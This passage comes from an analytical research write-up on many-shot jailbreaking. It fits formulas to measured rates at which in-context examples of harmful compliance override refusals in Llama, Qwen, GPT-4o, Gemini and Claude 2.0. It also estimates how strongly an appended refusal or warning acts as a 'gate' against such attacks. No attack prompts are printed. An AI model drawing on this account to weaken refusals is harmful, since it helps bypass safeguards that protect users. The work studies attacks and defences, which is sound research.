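In Chen and colleagues' results for Llama, one refusal at the end lowered the rate from 63.5% to 4.2%. To fit that drop, *r* has to be about 0.07, so each example would count 15 times as much as the one before it. One example of compliance would then give a rate of 62%, and 31 more would add less than two points. A refusal at the start or in the middle would have no visible effect. But in the experiment, a refusal in the middle lowered the rate by 21 points, and Qwen's undefended rate rose from 22.0% at 32 examples to 39.5% at 256.

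A more flexible kernel could have a separate weight for each position, such as the 5, 25 and 710 votes above. Those numbers match the three rates because we calculated them from the rates, so they need testing on other results, and they fail on two:

- If a refusal at the start is worth about 5 examples, ten refusals there should lower Llama's rate to 33%. The measured rate with ten was 55%, although the paper doesn't say exactly where they were in the prompt.
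- If the final refusal is worth 710 votes, more examples of compliance should gradually outweigh it. With 256 examples, the rate should be 26%, or 15% if the original fit used 64 examples instead of 32. Chen and colleagues report that it never exceeded 4.2% between 32 and 256 examples.

Part of the second error comes from the undefended curve. The override formula predicts that compliance keeps rising, but Llama's peaked at 63.5%. However, even if Llama's undefended rate at 256 examples was only 50%, 710 votes would reduce it to 21%.

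The final refusal is easier to describe as a gate, which reduces the weight of all the examples at once. Dividing the odds of compliance by 40 reduces an undefended rate of 63.5% to 4.2%, and any lower rate to less than 4.2%. The same description worked for Claude 2.0's warning, with a factor of 77. The fixed refusal also resembles a warning because it contains an instruction for the user to follow security guidelines. Placed after the request, it may act mainly as an instruction about how to answer.

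### The cost of the repairs

A kernel with both repairs would be

*p* = ( *c* *p*₀ + *g* Σ *w*ᵢ κᵢ *y*ᵢ ) / ( *c* + *g* Σ *w*ᵢ κᵢ )

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for an example of the new behaviour and 0 for an example of the trained behaviour, *w*ᵢ is the weight for the example's position, and *g* is the gate that instructions set. With no instruction and no position effect, *g* and every *w*ᵢ equal 1, which gives the original formula.

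The repaired formula needs a value of *g* for every instruction, and probably for every model, whereas the original predicted the effect of 20 refusals from a single fitted number, *c*. The same refusal after the request cut the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of 40 in Llama, 18 in Qwen and less than 3 in GPT-4o and Gemini. The position weights would also need fitting for each model and task, since an order that works well for one model or task rarely works well for another.

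Even a separate gate for each instruction may not be enough. In experiments on several models and four safety benchmarks, Wang et al. (2026) found that a few examples had opposite effects on two types of safety instruction. A fixed-weight average can move two starting rates in opposite directions only if the examples' average lies between them.

The formula also leaves out the effect of context length. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that a long context can weaken refusals whatever the examples contain. The formula could allow for this by making the prior weight *c* fall as the prompt grows, but then it would be hard to tell whether a rise in override came from the added examples or from the lower *c*.

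The rival accounts also need to be modified. Bayesian updating on independent examples and a single gradient step both give the same result whatever order the examples come in. A Bayesian account can treat a warning as strong evidence about which behaviour is appropriate, but it doesn't predict how strong that evidence should be.

Researchers could still get useful predictions from a gate if they fitted it on short prompts and then tested it on longer ones. Suppose a model switches to reversed film-review labels after 50 examples, and an instruction to use the usual labels cuts the odds of a reversed answer tenfold in short prompts. With a kernel and a gate of 0.1, the model given this instruction should switch after 500 examples. Under pure Bayes with two rules, the instruction subtracts 2.3 from the log-odds. It would take 17 more examples to make up that difference, so the model should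 switch after about 67.
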